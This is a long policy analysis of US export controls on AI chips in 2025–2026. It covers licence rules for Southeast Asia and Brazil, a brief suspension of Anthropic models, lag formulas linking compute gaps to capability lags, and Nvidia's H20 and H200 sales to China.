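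American companies are exempt from the new requirement in the five countries. If the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, the seller only has to report the transaction. Google can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian or Japanese company needs one for the same chips. The Diffusion Rule would have let Japanese and American companies apply for the same worldwide approval, but the new exemption covers only American companies.

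American companies are also no longer subject to the Diffusion Rule's 7% limit for each middle-tier country. A company can now concentrate its Asian capacity in Malaysia, provided it stays within the limits on serving Chinese customers. BIS no longer tries to control how much computing power leaves the United States and is paying more attention to who owns it.

Exempting companies with American parents makes sense if the main danger is smuggling, because those parents have more to lose from breaking US law and prosecutors can reach them easily. But nationality is a crude measure of risk. A well-run Singaporean bank faces more paperwork than an American start-up with no record of handling controlled chips. The exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, whether or not BIS intended it.

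BIS aimed part of the rule at governments. If a country tolerates evasion, the United States may restrict imports from it, require new licences, downgrade its status under US export law or blacklist the companies involved. A government that fails to police a few chip dealers could therefore hurt its exporters in other industries. Countries not on the list also have a reason to pay attention, since they could be added without a new treaty or a vote in Congress.

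Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, according to the announcement by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS also put it into force without first asking for comments, a procedure that agencies often reserve for emergencies (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies and governments have until 19 January 2027 to comment, so the list and the exemption could still change.

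The reasons for listing the Southeast Asian countries were fairly clear. The rule followed reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that had allegedly passed Nvidia chips worth more than $7.5 billion to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Pax Silica offered little protection, since Singapore was listed less than a year after becoming one of its first seven signatories. None of the other four listed countries had joined.

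Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) notes that BIS gave no specific reason for it and suggests that the most likely explanation is the large data center that ByteDance's TikTok plans in the north-eastern port of Pecém. If that is right, BIS listed Brazil more to prevent Chinese companies from using chips there than because anyone had caught Brazilian dealers smuggling them.

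### What governments have chosen

Malaysia has the most at stake. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told operators they should comply. The government also asked Washington to clarify the requirements and planned to notify the 117 data center projects it had approved, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Customs officials were already checking whether companies had illegally re-exported chips.

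Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that he was prepared to accept American conditions on American companies but not similar restrictions on companies from China or anywhere else, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He had already conveyed this position to President Trump at a summit in Manila. Anwar argued that Malaysia needed American investment and cited a $15 billion project by Google.

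Anwar and BIS may not have been talking about the same thing. Anwar described a condition that chips produced in Malaysia by American companies could be exported only to the United States. The November rule covers chips going into Malaysian data centers, and BIS's summary of it contains no such condition. Anwar may have had other trade negotiations in mind. The refusal to restrict Chinese investors matters either way, because Chinese companies are major customers of Malaysia's data centers. The new rule doesn't forbid them to invest, but it makes it much harder for them to use American chips once they have.

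The other Southeast Asian governments were more cautious in public. Ang (2026) collected their first responses in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*. Singapore insisted that it did not condone companies using their links with the country to evade other countries' laws, and it opened talks with US officials. Thailand's vice minister for commerce promised closer scrutiny of data centers because the country did not want to become a transit point for chips going to China. Indonesia asked its industry what the rule would cost. Indonesian authorities had raided Megaspeed's local office earlier in the year in an inquiry the FBI had requested.

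Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, called US claims that the country had excess capacity "misguided and wrong", according to a headline in The Straits Times. So far, though, Singapore seems to be enforcing the rule while disputing its place on the list.

Brazil's government responded by assessing the impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Its 2024 national AI plan calls for about 23 billion reais (roughly $4 billion) of spending over four years, including on a powerful public supercomputer. On the day BIS released the rule, Queiroz (2026) warned in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* that the new licences could affect both the supercomputer purchase and the private data centers that Brazil is encouraging through an incentive programme called Redata. Queiroz also stressed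 that this was not an embargo, because Washington can approve the sales.

India has gone further in building public computing power. In March 2024 its government approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about 10,370 crore rupees, or $1.25 billion, over five years. Part of the money subsidises AI chip rental for start-ups and researchers. By late 2025 the programme offered more than 38,000 chips, which private companies own and operate. Some are much weaker than an H100, so their total computing power was well below that of the 50,000 H100s that the Diffusion Rule would have allocated to India for ordinary licences.

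Funding computing power through programmes like these gives a government more say over who uses the chips and at what price, and makes the country less dependent on American cloud companies. The country still depends on American suppliers and is subject to American export controls. The chips in India's programme are almost all American designs, from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and the large cloud companies, and Brazil may need a US licence to equip its supercomputer.

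The alternative is to buy from China. In May 2025, a week after BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 units of Huawei's Ascend AI hardware by 2026. The minister's office withdrew the remarks a day later, and the trade ministry called the project private. The episode suggests Malaysian officials were interested in Chinese hardware but did not want to be seen choosing it over Nvidia's. The quantity was also tiny for a country planning gigawatts of data centers.

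### The 2026 order on Anthropic's models

The Diffusion Rule had restricted exports of model weights but let foreign customers use American models over the internet. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5, its most advanced public model, and Mythos 5, the more capable cybersecurity system that Fable 5 was built on. The suspension was brief. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

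The restriction also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if the release happens inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

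According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration of the jailbreak uncovering a few minor, known software flaws, and argued that other public models could find them too. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) adds that officials may have feared that a group linked to China would use the jailbreak to reach Mythos 5, but this rests on anonymous sources.

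The order did not distinguish between allies and adversaries. A British hospital lost access on the same terms as a Chinese military laboratory would have. The government introduced levels of access only when it began to relax the restrictions, letting some American companies back in while everyone else had to wait. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that these companies were allowed to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. DW describes them as a small group of cybersecurity firms.

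On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 no longer needed a licence for export, re-export or release to foreign nationals, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In return, Anthropic had promised to find and fix security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards for later models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, with lower usage limits for the first week.

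The licence requirement lasted 18 days. In November BIS also deleted the Diffusion Rule's category for model weights, so its regulations no longer specifically control advanced closed models. But the government had not relied on that category in June. It had acted by letter, without a published rule or public comment period, and could presumably do so again. Foreign governments that use American models now know that they can lose access within an evening for reasons unrelated to them.

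### Do the conditions bind countries or drive them away?

Supporters of conditional access expect it to tie other countries to American technology. Their best example is the UAE, which accepted American security terms and promised to invest in the United States. The first responses to the November rule also fit this expectation, since none of the five governments threatened to replace Nvidia with Huawei and several promised within days to improve enforcement.

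These responses show that governments want American chips badly enough to accept conditions, but not that the conditions make them dependent on the chips. Much of that dependence comes from using them. Engineers who have written their software with Nvidia's tools would have to adapt it for Huawei's chips, and a company with thousands of Nvidia processors has good reason to buy more. Every sale increases this dependence, while refusing or delaying a licence weakens it. This is why some officials in the Trump administration wanted to export more, and why a strict licensing policy could undermine the dependence its supporters hope for.

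Critics expect countries to resent American supervision and look elsewhere, and there is such resentment in the Philippines, which joined Pax Silica in April 2026. The United States and the Philippine government planned a 4,000-acre industrial zone there for AI and advanced manufacturing. Joshua Bingcang, a Philippine official, said in May that Washington had asked for the zone to operate under US law and for American staff to have diplomatic immunity, and that the Philippines had refused. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of Pax Silica, denied that the United States had sought immunity. Farmers' groups and left-wing politicians opposed the project as a threat to the country's land and sovereignty.

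Yet the Philippines remained a member, just as Malaysia told its data centers to comply while Anwar was rejecting limits on Chinese investors. Both governments bargained over the terms but did not walk away, partly because China has not been able to offer a comparable supply of chips. Large data centers have had little alternative to American chips, although Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* describes Southeast Asia's dilemma as a choice between American and Chinese technology.

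Data center owners can also build in a country that is not on the list, an option that neither side of this argument considers much. A Singaporean company that expects trouble getting a licence for Malaysia could put its next data center in India or Japan and still buy from Nvidia. The United States would keep the sale, China would gain nothing, and Malaysia would lose the investment. American companies have no such reason to leave, so Malaysia might keep much of its industry but own less of it.

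It is too early to tell which of these effects will be largest, because the licence requirement is less than three weeks old and data centers take years to plan and build. The frequent policy changes may also do some damage. In less than two years, a Malaysian company has faced a national cap that never took effect, a return to mostly unrestricted buying, a draft that would have required permission for almost every order, and now a licence requirement that exempts its American competitors. Lenders will struggle to account for a rule that may be gone before a data center is finished, even if they could account for a strict one that lasted.

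That uncertainty gives governments a reason to keep a Chinese option open where they can do so easily. This is hard with chips, because switching is expensive and alternatives are scarce, but much easier with AI models. In late 2025, Singapore's national AI programme released a version of its Southeast Asian language model based on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, even as the country was preparing to sign the Pax Silica declaration.

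## How a shortage of chips turns into a delay

Singapore could build on Qwen because Chinese developers had stayed fairly close to the American frontier despite having far fewer advanced chips. A developer with less computing power can usually do later what the leader does now, because methods improve and chips accumulate. The length of the delay depends on how large the shortage is and how fast the frontier advances.

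### From a compute gap to a capability lag

Better methods and data allow a developer to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Researchers account for this with a measure called effective compute, which is the physical computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If a new method halves the operations needed for a given result, a developer with 10,000 H100s can do what previously took 20,000, so its effective compute has doubled.

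Suppose two sides use equally good methods, but the leader has R times as much computing power and its effective compute grows by a factor of g every year. The follower is now where the leader was L years ago. Over those L years the leader's effective compute grew by a factor of gᴸ, which must equal the gap between them:

gᴸ = R, so L = ln(R) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the leader has ten times the computing power and g is 12, the lag is 2.30 / 2.48, or about 0.9 years. If g is only 6, it is 2.30 / 1.79, or about 1.3 years. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates for the United States and China.

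The lag grows much more slowly than the gap in effective compute. Going from a tenfold to a hundredfold gap only doubles the lag, because the follower has to make up two tenfold increases instead of one. The lag is shorter when the frontier advances faster, even if the follower still has a tenth of the leader's effective compute. Being six months behind in a fast period can therefore mean the same difference in capability as being a year behind in a slow one.

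### Putting current estimates into the formula

The computing power that developers use to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of estimates that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November. Efficiency is much harder to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gave a best guess of tenfold growth a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. An older, widely used estimate is threefold. Multiplying growth in computing power by growth in efficiency gives a g of 50 with the newer estimate and 15 with the older one.

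| Compute gap (R) | Lag if g = 6 | g = 12 | g = 15 | g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 months | 3.3 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 10.8 months | 7.8 | 7.1 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 15.4 months | 11.1 | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 30.8 months | 22.2 | 20.4 | 14.1 |

Across Epoch AI's full range of efficiency estimates, a tenfold gap in computing power would cause a lag of 5 to 12 months. Anson Ho, who wrote the February article, suggests that any best guess is somewhat arbitrary. Efficiency is hard to measure because developers seldom publish how much computing power they used, and models soon reach the top of the benchmarks. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also finds that existing estimates differ by a factor of ten.

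The rate that matters most for a follower is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measured this by tracking the most efficient models at each capability level from 2023 to 2025. MIRI got 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how it averaged the results, and expected about 20-fold for the following year. With 20-fold progress, g would be 100 and a tenfold gap would mean a lag of six months. Catching up may be faster than advancing the frontier partly because followers can learn from the leader's finished models.

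Training compute may not keep growing fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, and training runs can't outgrow the chip supply forever. If training compute also grew 2.5-fold a year while efficiency still improved tenfold, the lag from a tenfold compute gap would rise from 7.1 to 8.6 months.

The ratio between two countries may be the wrong R for the formula, because many companies share a country's chips and one company trains each model. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15%, which gives an R of about 5. In the forecasting group's scenario, however, China puts 10% of the world's computing power into a single national project, while the largest American project has 15 to 20%. That lowers R to between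 1.5 and 2, and with a g of 15 to 50 the lag is one to three months. The group itself forecast a lag of three to six months. Between individual companies, R can be much larger. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Export controls cause only part of any such gap. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that they make computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, and cites reports that those companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025. Together these figures give a gap of 4 × 1.6, or 6.4. With a g of 50, the lag would be 5.7 months, with 4.3 due to lower spending and 1.4 due to the controls. The controls' share is about a quarter whatever the value of g. The true share could be larger, because Chinese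 companies might have spent more if they could have bought the best chips.

This assumes that the gap stays the same size. If the leader's computing power grew fivefold a year and the follower's only threefold, a tenfold gap would become 28-fold in two years. With g still at 50, the lag would grow from about 7 months to 10. Controls that slow the growth of a country's chip supply can therefore have a larger effect in later years than in the first.

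### Who gains from a more efficient method

Efficiency gains often don't help the side with fewer chips catch up, and *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why. When training becomes cheaper, more developers can afford a given level of performance, which is called the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But developers who could already afford that level can now get a better model for the same money, which is called the performance effect.

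If the inventor of a method that triples efficiency publishes it, both sides' effective compute triples and a tenfold gap remains tenfold. The follower reaches the leader's old level sooner, but by then the leader has advanced too. If the follower invented the method and keeps it private, the gap shrinks to 3.3-fold. With a g of 50, the lag falls from 7.1 to 3.7 months, then returns to 7.1 once the leader finds or copies the method. If only the leader has the method, the gap widens to thirtyfold and the lag grows to 10.4 months.

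Pilz and colleagues expect secrecy to help the leaders more often, because leaders can hire larger teams and attract top researchers. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Such secrets don't last long, though. The AI Futures Project points out that companies learn a lot by talking to a rival's model, reading published papers and hiring the rival's researchers.

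A published method may even help the leader more. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that some methods save proportionally more computing power in larger training runs. According to Epoch AI's account of their experiments, the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM in a run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in one of 3 × 10¹⁶. If other methods scaled like this, a developer with ten times the computing power would get about 2.6 times the efficiency gain from the same method. But that ratio is not reliable at the frontier, because the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ operations and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the largest training runs above 10²⁶.

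The follower can catch up completely where extra performance stops being useful. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a richer developer gains almost nothing by improving them further. The same may be true of some military uses. Once both sides' drones can recognise vehicles accurately enough for the task, a larger model gives little advantage.

### Scarcity makes substitutes more valuable

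In 1932 the British economist John Hicks argued that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to others, businesses have more reason to invent ways of using less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. A method that saves the computing power of 1,000 H100s is worth about $25 million to a company that can buy the chips for $25,000 each. If controls raise the price by 60%, the method is worth $40 million. A company that cannot get more chips at any price may value it even more, because the alternative is to give up the work those chips would have done. For the same reason, controls raise the return on designing domestic chips, renting foreign ones, smuggling, and copying other developers' models.

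Chinese developers seem to have responded to the chip shortage by focusing on efficiency. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes this focus partly to limited computing power and capital, and partly to the government's priorities. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) goes further and treats DeepSeek's advances in memory management and synthetic data as "rational market responses" to a misguided policy.

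Still, not every Chinese efficiency gain is a result of the controls. Large American companies can buy more chips, but they also have a strong incentive to cut computing costs, because the savings grow with spending. A 10% cut saves $10 million for a developer that spends $100 million, but $1 billion for one that spends $10 billion. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score with frontier models had fallen five- to tenfold a year, and attributed about threefold of that to better algorithms.

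An innovation prompted by a chip shortage does not necessarily make up for the missing chips, because a developer with plenty of chips could use the same method. For controls to backfire, they would have to push developers into research that they would otherwise have neglected and that produces better results than expected, without the leader getting the same benefit. This is more plausible for domestic chips than for training methods, which competitors can copy. A domestic chipmaker with guaranteed customers gains revenue and manufacturing experience that it can use to improve its next product.

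### Buying time as costs fall

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report published in August, models how falling costs affect governments' efforts to keep dangerous AI capabilities from actors they don't trust. Each actor in the model compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. Once a frontier developer has demonstrated the capability, that cost falls as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. At first, only a few actors find the capability worth the cost. Their number grows as the cost falls, and increasingly exceeds the number that governments are willing to tolerate.

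Export controls raise the cost of acquiring a capability, which mostly affects buyers who barely found it worthwhile before. A determined state may pay the higher price, while a less interested buyer waits. Enforcement has to cover more and more potential buyers, so a control can weaken even if nobody changes the policy. The regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and Sytsma finds that governments can influence two of them.

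Epoch AI's figures, which are not part of Sytsma's model, allow a rough estimate of the delay. Chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year. If training efficiency also triples each year, the cost of training a model to a fixed level falls by a factor of about 4.5 annually. A control that makes computing power 60% more expensive then delays a buyer with a fixed budget by just under four months, and one that makes it ten times as expensive delays the buyer by about a year and a half. If efficiency instead improves tenfold each year, these delays shrink to about two months and ten months.

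This is a different aim from staying ahead of a rival. In the lag formula, a leader that keeps its tenfold advantage in chips stays ahead indefinitely. But the follower can still acquire any particular dangerous capability and do harm with it, even if the leader has a newer model. Sytsma therefore recommends enforcement methods whose costs rise slowly as the number of actors grows, and using the delay to build defences. Governments could focus on the other things an actor needs to cause harm. For a biological weapon, these might include laboratory materials, which could stay scarce after the models are widely available.

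### What the simple estimate leaves out

According to Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, companies use most of their research computing for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. A chip shortage therefore also slows the search for better methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this link and concludes that if research computing grew half as fast, the length of the tasks AI can complete would also grow half as fast. The formula assumes that both sides share the same methods, so a follower that can't copy the leader's methods could fall further behind than the formula predicts.

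Serving users takes chips as well. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. A Chinese company with a popular chatbot has to divide a smaller supply of chips between these uses. Even if its model matches an American one, it cannot run as many copies. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes this difference in capacity as a more important American advantage than the lead in model quality.

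Talent could offset some of the shortage. China graduates twice as many doctoral students in science and engineering as the United States, but the AI Futures Project argues that researchers without chips can't test their ideas. It estimates that even a thousandfold increase in research talent, with every added researcher as good as the best humans, would speed up progress only 25 times, so it dismisses a possible two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent. That conclusion seems premature, because if the returns to talent diminished at a steady rate, such an advantage could still speed up progress by as much as 40 to 90%.

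Better data can also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability. Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for much of the progress researchers have credited to algorithms. A developer with unusually good data could do better than its chip supply suggests, although generating synthetic data also uses chips.

Copying may distort the estimate most. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. This apparent thirtyfold efficiency gain depends on someone having already trained the original, and distillation would not have helped the developer build a model better than the original.

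*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances through its own research and by absorbing the leader's knowledge. The paper assumes that the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up takes longer than the original lag because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. For both assumptions to hold, copying and other spillovers must supply 81% of the follower's progress at the start, so halving the follower's own research would slow it by less than 10% at first. The model probably understates the effect of a chip shortage, because it assumes that knowledge spreads at the same rate however few chips the follower has, when a developer also needs chips to train on what it copies.

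## Selling China older American chips

A Chinese developer short of chips can buy them from Nvidia if both governments allow it. For most of the period since 2023, the United States has let China buy chips well behind the best American ones, and from 2025 it also sought a share of the revenue. These sales were meant to keep Chinese customers loyal to American suppliers without letting China catch up. By November 2026, few of the newest chips covered by this policy had reached mainland China, largely because the Chinese government did not want many of them.

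### The H20 and the 15% share

Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a licence until April 2025, when the US government told it by letter that it needed one. The letter also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, neither of which TPP measures. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for inventory and supplier orders it could no longer use.

Three months later the Trump administration reversed itself and assured Nvidia that it could resume sales, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed sales to China. The arrangement's legal basis was doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Later that month, Nvidia told investors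 that the government had not published any regulation to implement it.

Lutnick also argued bluntly for selling, saying in July that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". The Financial Times reported that senior Chinese officials found his remarks insulting and that regulators began to discourage companies from buying the H20. China's internet regulator also summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the chip, which Nvidia denied.

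Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, according to a summary of its earnings call by the software company VectorShift. Its total revenue that quarter was $57 billion, according to NVIDIA's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). In the quarter when the licence requirement took effect, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s before it had to stop. The government's 15% share of the later $50 million would have been $7.5 million.

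### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

In December 2025, after a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. This was a much bigger concession than allowing sales of the H20, a cut-down chip made for China. American companies had been buying the H200 since 2024, and it has the same TPP as the H100, or 6.7 times that of the H20. It was "older" only because Nvidia had since released its Blackwell chips.

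The Bureau of Industry and Security turned the decision into a rule on 15 January 2026. It now reviews applications to export a chip to China or Macau case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip has a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as an example along with the H200, falls just under both limits.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within both limits? |
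|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia can't use the policy to sell a new chip designed for China, as the H20 was.

BIS also capped the volume. For each product, a seller may ship China and Macau at most half the total computing power it has shipped to customers in the United States since the product came out. If American customers have bought a million H200s, China and Macau can buy up to 500,000. The cap is fairly loose because it counts every past American sale, including sales from years when the chip was Nvidia's best. It also does not depend on how much computing power China already has.

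Exporters must certify that their sales to China won't delay any American order for advanced chips or take factory capacity away from chips of similar or better quality for American users. This is hard to promise because TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell chips with closely related processes and, according to VectorShift, Nvidia was already short of factory capacity in late 2025.

The rule also bars selling the chips for military, intelligence or weapons use, and it requires the exporter to describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer checks its own customers. If the buyer will rent out the chips, the exporter must list the intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Companies that rent out the chips also may not transfer model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba runs a cloud business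 and publishes open-weight models. Read literally, the rule could stop it from publishing a model that it trained on licensed H200s, though it is hard to see how BIS would enforce that.

Finally, an independent American laboratory has to test a sample from every shipment, and it has to do so in the United States. Chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan must therefore cross the Pacific and back before they can go to China, and Nvidia owes a 25% tariff when they enter the United States. The president imposed this tariff separately and the BIS rule doesn't mention it, but the rule's testing requirement ensures that the chips pass through American customs. A laboratory in Taiwan could presumably check the specifications just as well, so the detour makes more sense as a way to raise money from Chinese sales without taxing an export, which was the problem with the 15% share.

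BIS kept the presumption of denial for better chips, for shipments that bypass the United States, and for Chinese companies' data centers in other countries. Tencent could therefore apply for H200s in Shanghai with some hope of approval, but an application for the same chips in Osaka would face a presumption of denial.

These conditions depend on careful vetting, and there are signs that officials did not always vet carefully. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to approve sales faster. In November the New York Times found that the department had cleared a Beijing company called New Matrix to assemble H200 servers, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). New Matrix had an empty office and ties to Wise Road, a blacklisted Chinese firm. The rule excludes blacklisted companies,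 but officials need time to identify companies that are only connected to one.

### The chips that stopped in Hong Kong

Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved licences to sell China more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to House committee records reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). If they were all H200s, they could do as much arithmetic as two to three million of Huawei's Ascend 910Bs. That is more than one forecast of China's total Ascend production through the end of 2025.

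But the records mark these chips "Approved, not shipped". On 14 July, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) adds that the "very small quantity" he described included chips sent to Hong Kong. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that more Chinese buyers were getting licences during this time.

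The main obstacle was now the Chinese government. Officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to import limited numbers of H200s for training models, but should prioritize Chinese chips for running them. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. The Information first reported these details in July, and AsiaOne repeated them in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

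The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company is thought to have had American permission for up to 100,000, but that most of those had to stay outside the mainland. The January rule allows the chips to go only to users in China or Macau, so "outside the mainland" most likely means Hong Kong, which BIS treats as part of China but which has its own customs border.

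By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The available figures don't fit together well:

| Measure | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| BIS approvals, December 2025 to May 2026 (Nvidia and AMD) | More than 879,000 |
| H200s in storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Possible total of Beijing's import approvals | Fewer than 200,000 |
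| Chips implied by Nvidia's licensed sales, August to October 2026 | Roughly 70,000 to 95,000 |
| H200s received by each of several large Chinese companies | About 10,000 |

The fourth line is an estimate. Nvidia disclosed on 17 November that it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter ending 25 October. At $25,000 to $35,000 each, that would be 70,000 to 95,000 chips, while 600,000 would have cost at least $15 billion. Earlier sales can't explain the difference, since Kessler described exports as minimal in mid-July. Perhaps Nvidia or its distributors still owned most of the stockpile and had not yet counted it as sold, or many of the chips had arrived without a licence, or the two anonymous sources were wrong. The $2.4 billion is the most reliable of these figures because Nvidia reported it to its investors.

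On the same earnings call, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia also left the chips out of its forecast for the next quarter. That omission alone would have been weak evidence of a halt, because Nvidia's previous forecast also assumed no revenue from data center chips in China, and the company then sold $2.4 billion of them.

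Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) interprets the halt as a retreat under pressure from Washington. The timing fits, since Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales as chief executive, had resigned the week before, and the board had just set up a committee on national security and export controls. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of national security "making major changes in our marketplace", as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports. But Nvidia wasn't giving up much. The sales made up 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue it reported for the quarter, and it had little reason to send more chips to Hong Kong if customers couldn't bring them into mainland China.

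### Do sales keep Chinese developers dependent?

Huang argued for years that leaving the Chinese market would hurt the United States. On this view, selling chips to China keeps Chinese engineers tied to Nvidia's programming tools and deprives Huawei of customers whose money and complaints would help it improve. The argument could still be right even though Huang had a large commercial interest in it. He estimated the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year.

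Chinese demand for Nvidia's chips has lasted. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (over $800,000) on the mainland, about three times as much as a year earlier. A Reuters review of more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and other documents, described in *Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI* (2026), found over $3 billion in Chinese computing projects built around restricted Nvidia chips, including projects at universities and regional computing centers. The total includes buildings and power systems, as well as plans that may never go ahead.

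This evidence supports Huang's argument less than it seems to. Chinese buyers still wanted Nvidia's chips after four years in which the United States had mostly blocked sales of the better ones. Their preference seems to come from the quality of the chips and the software they have already written, and it survived without a steady supply of new licences. It might have weakened eventually, but these figures don't show how soon.

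The claim about Huawei depends on what a Chinese company would do if it couldn't buy an H200. Suppose Nvidia sells 200,000 of them. If Chinese chipmakers can sell everything they make anyway, they lose no business, and China gains the full computing power of 200,000 H200s. If Chinese chips of equal power would otherwise have filled half of those orders, China gains the power of only 100,000 H200s, and its chipmakers lose the equivalent sales. The more a sale hurts Huawei, the less computing power it adds. Much of the disagreement between supporters and opponents is about what share of H200 sales would replace sales of Chinese chips.

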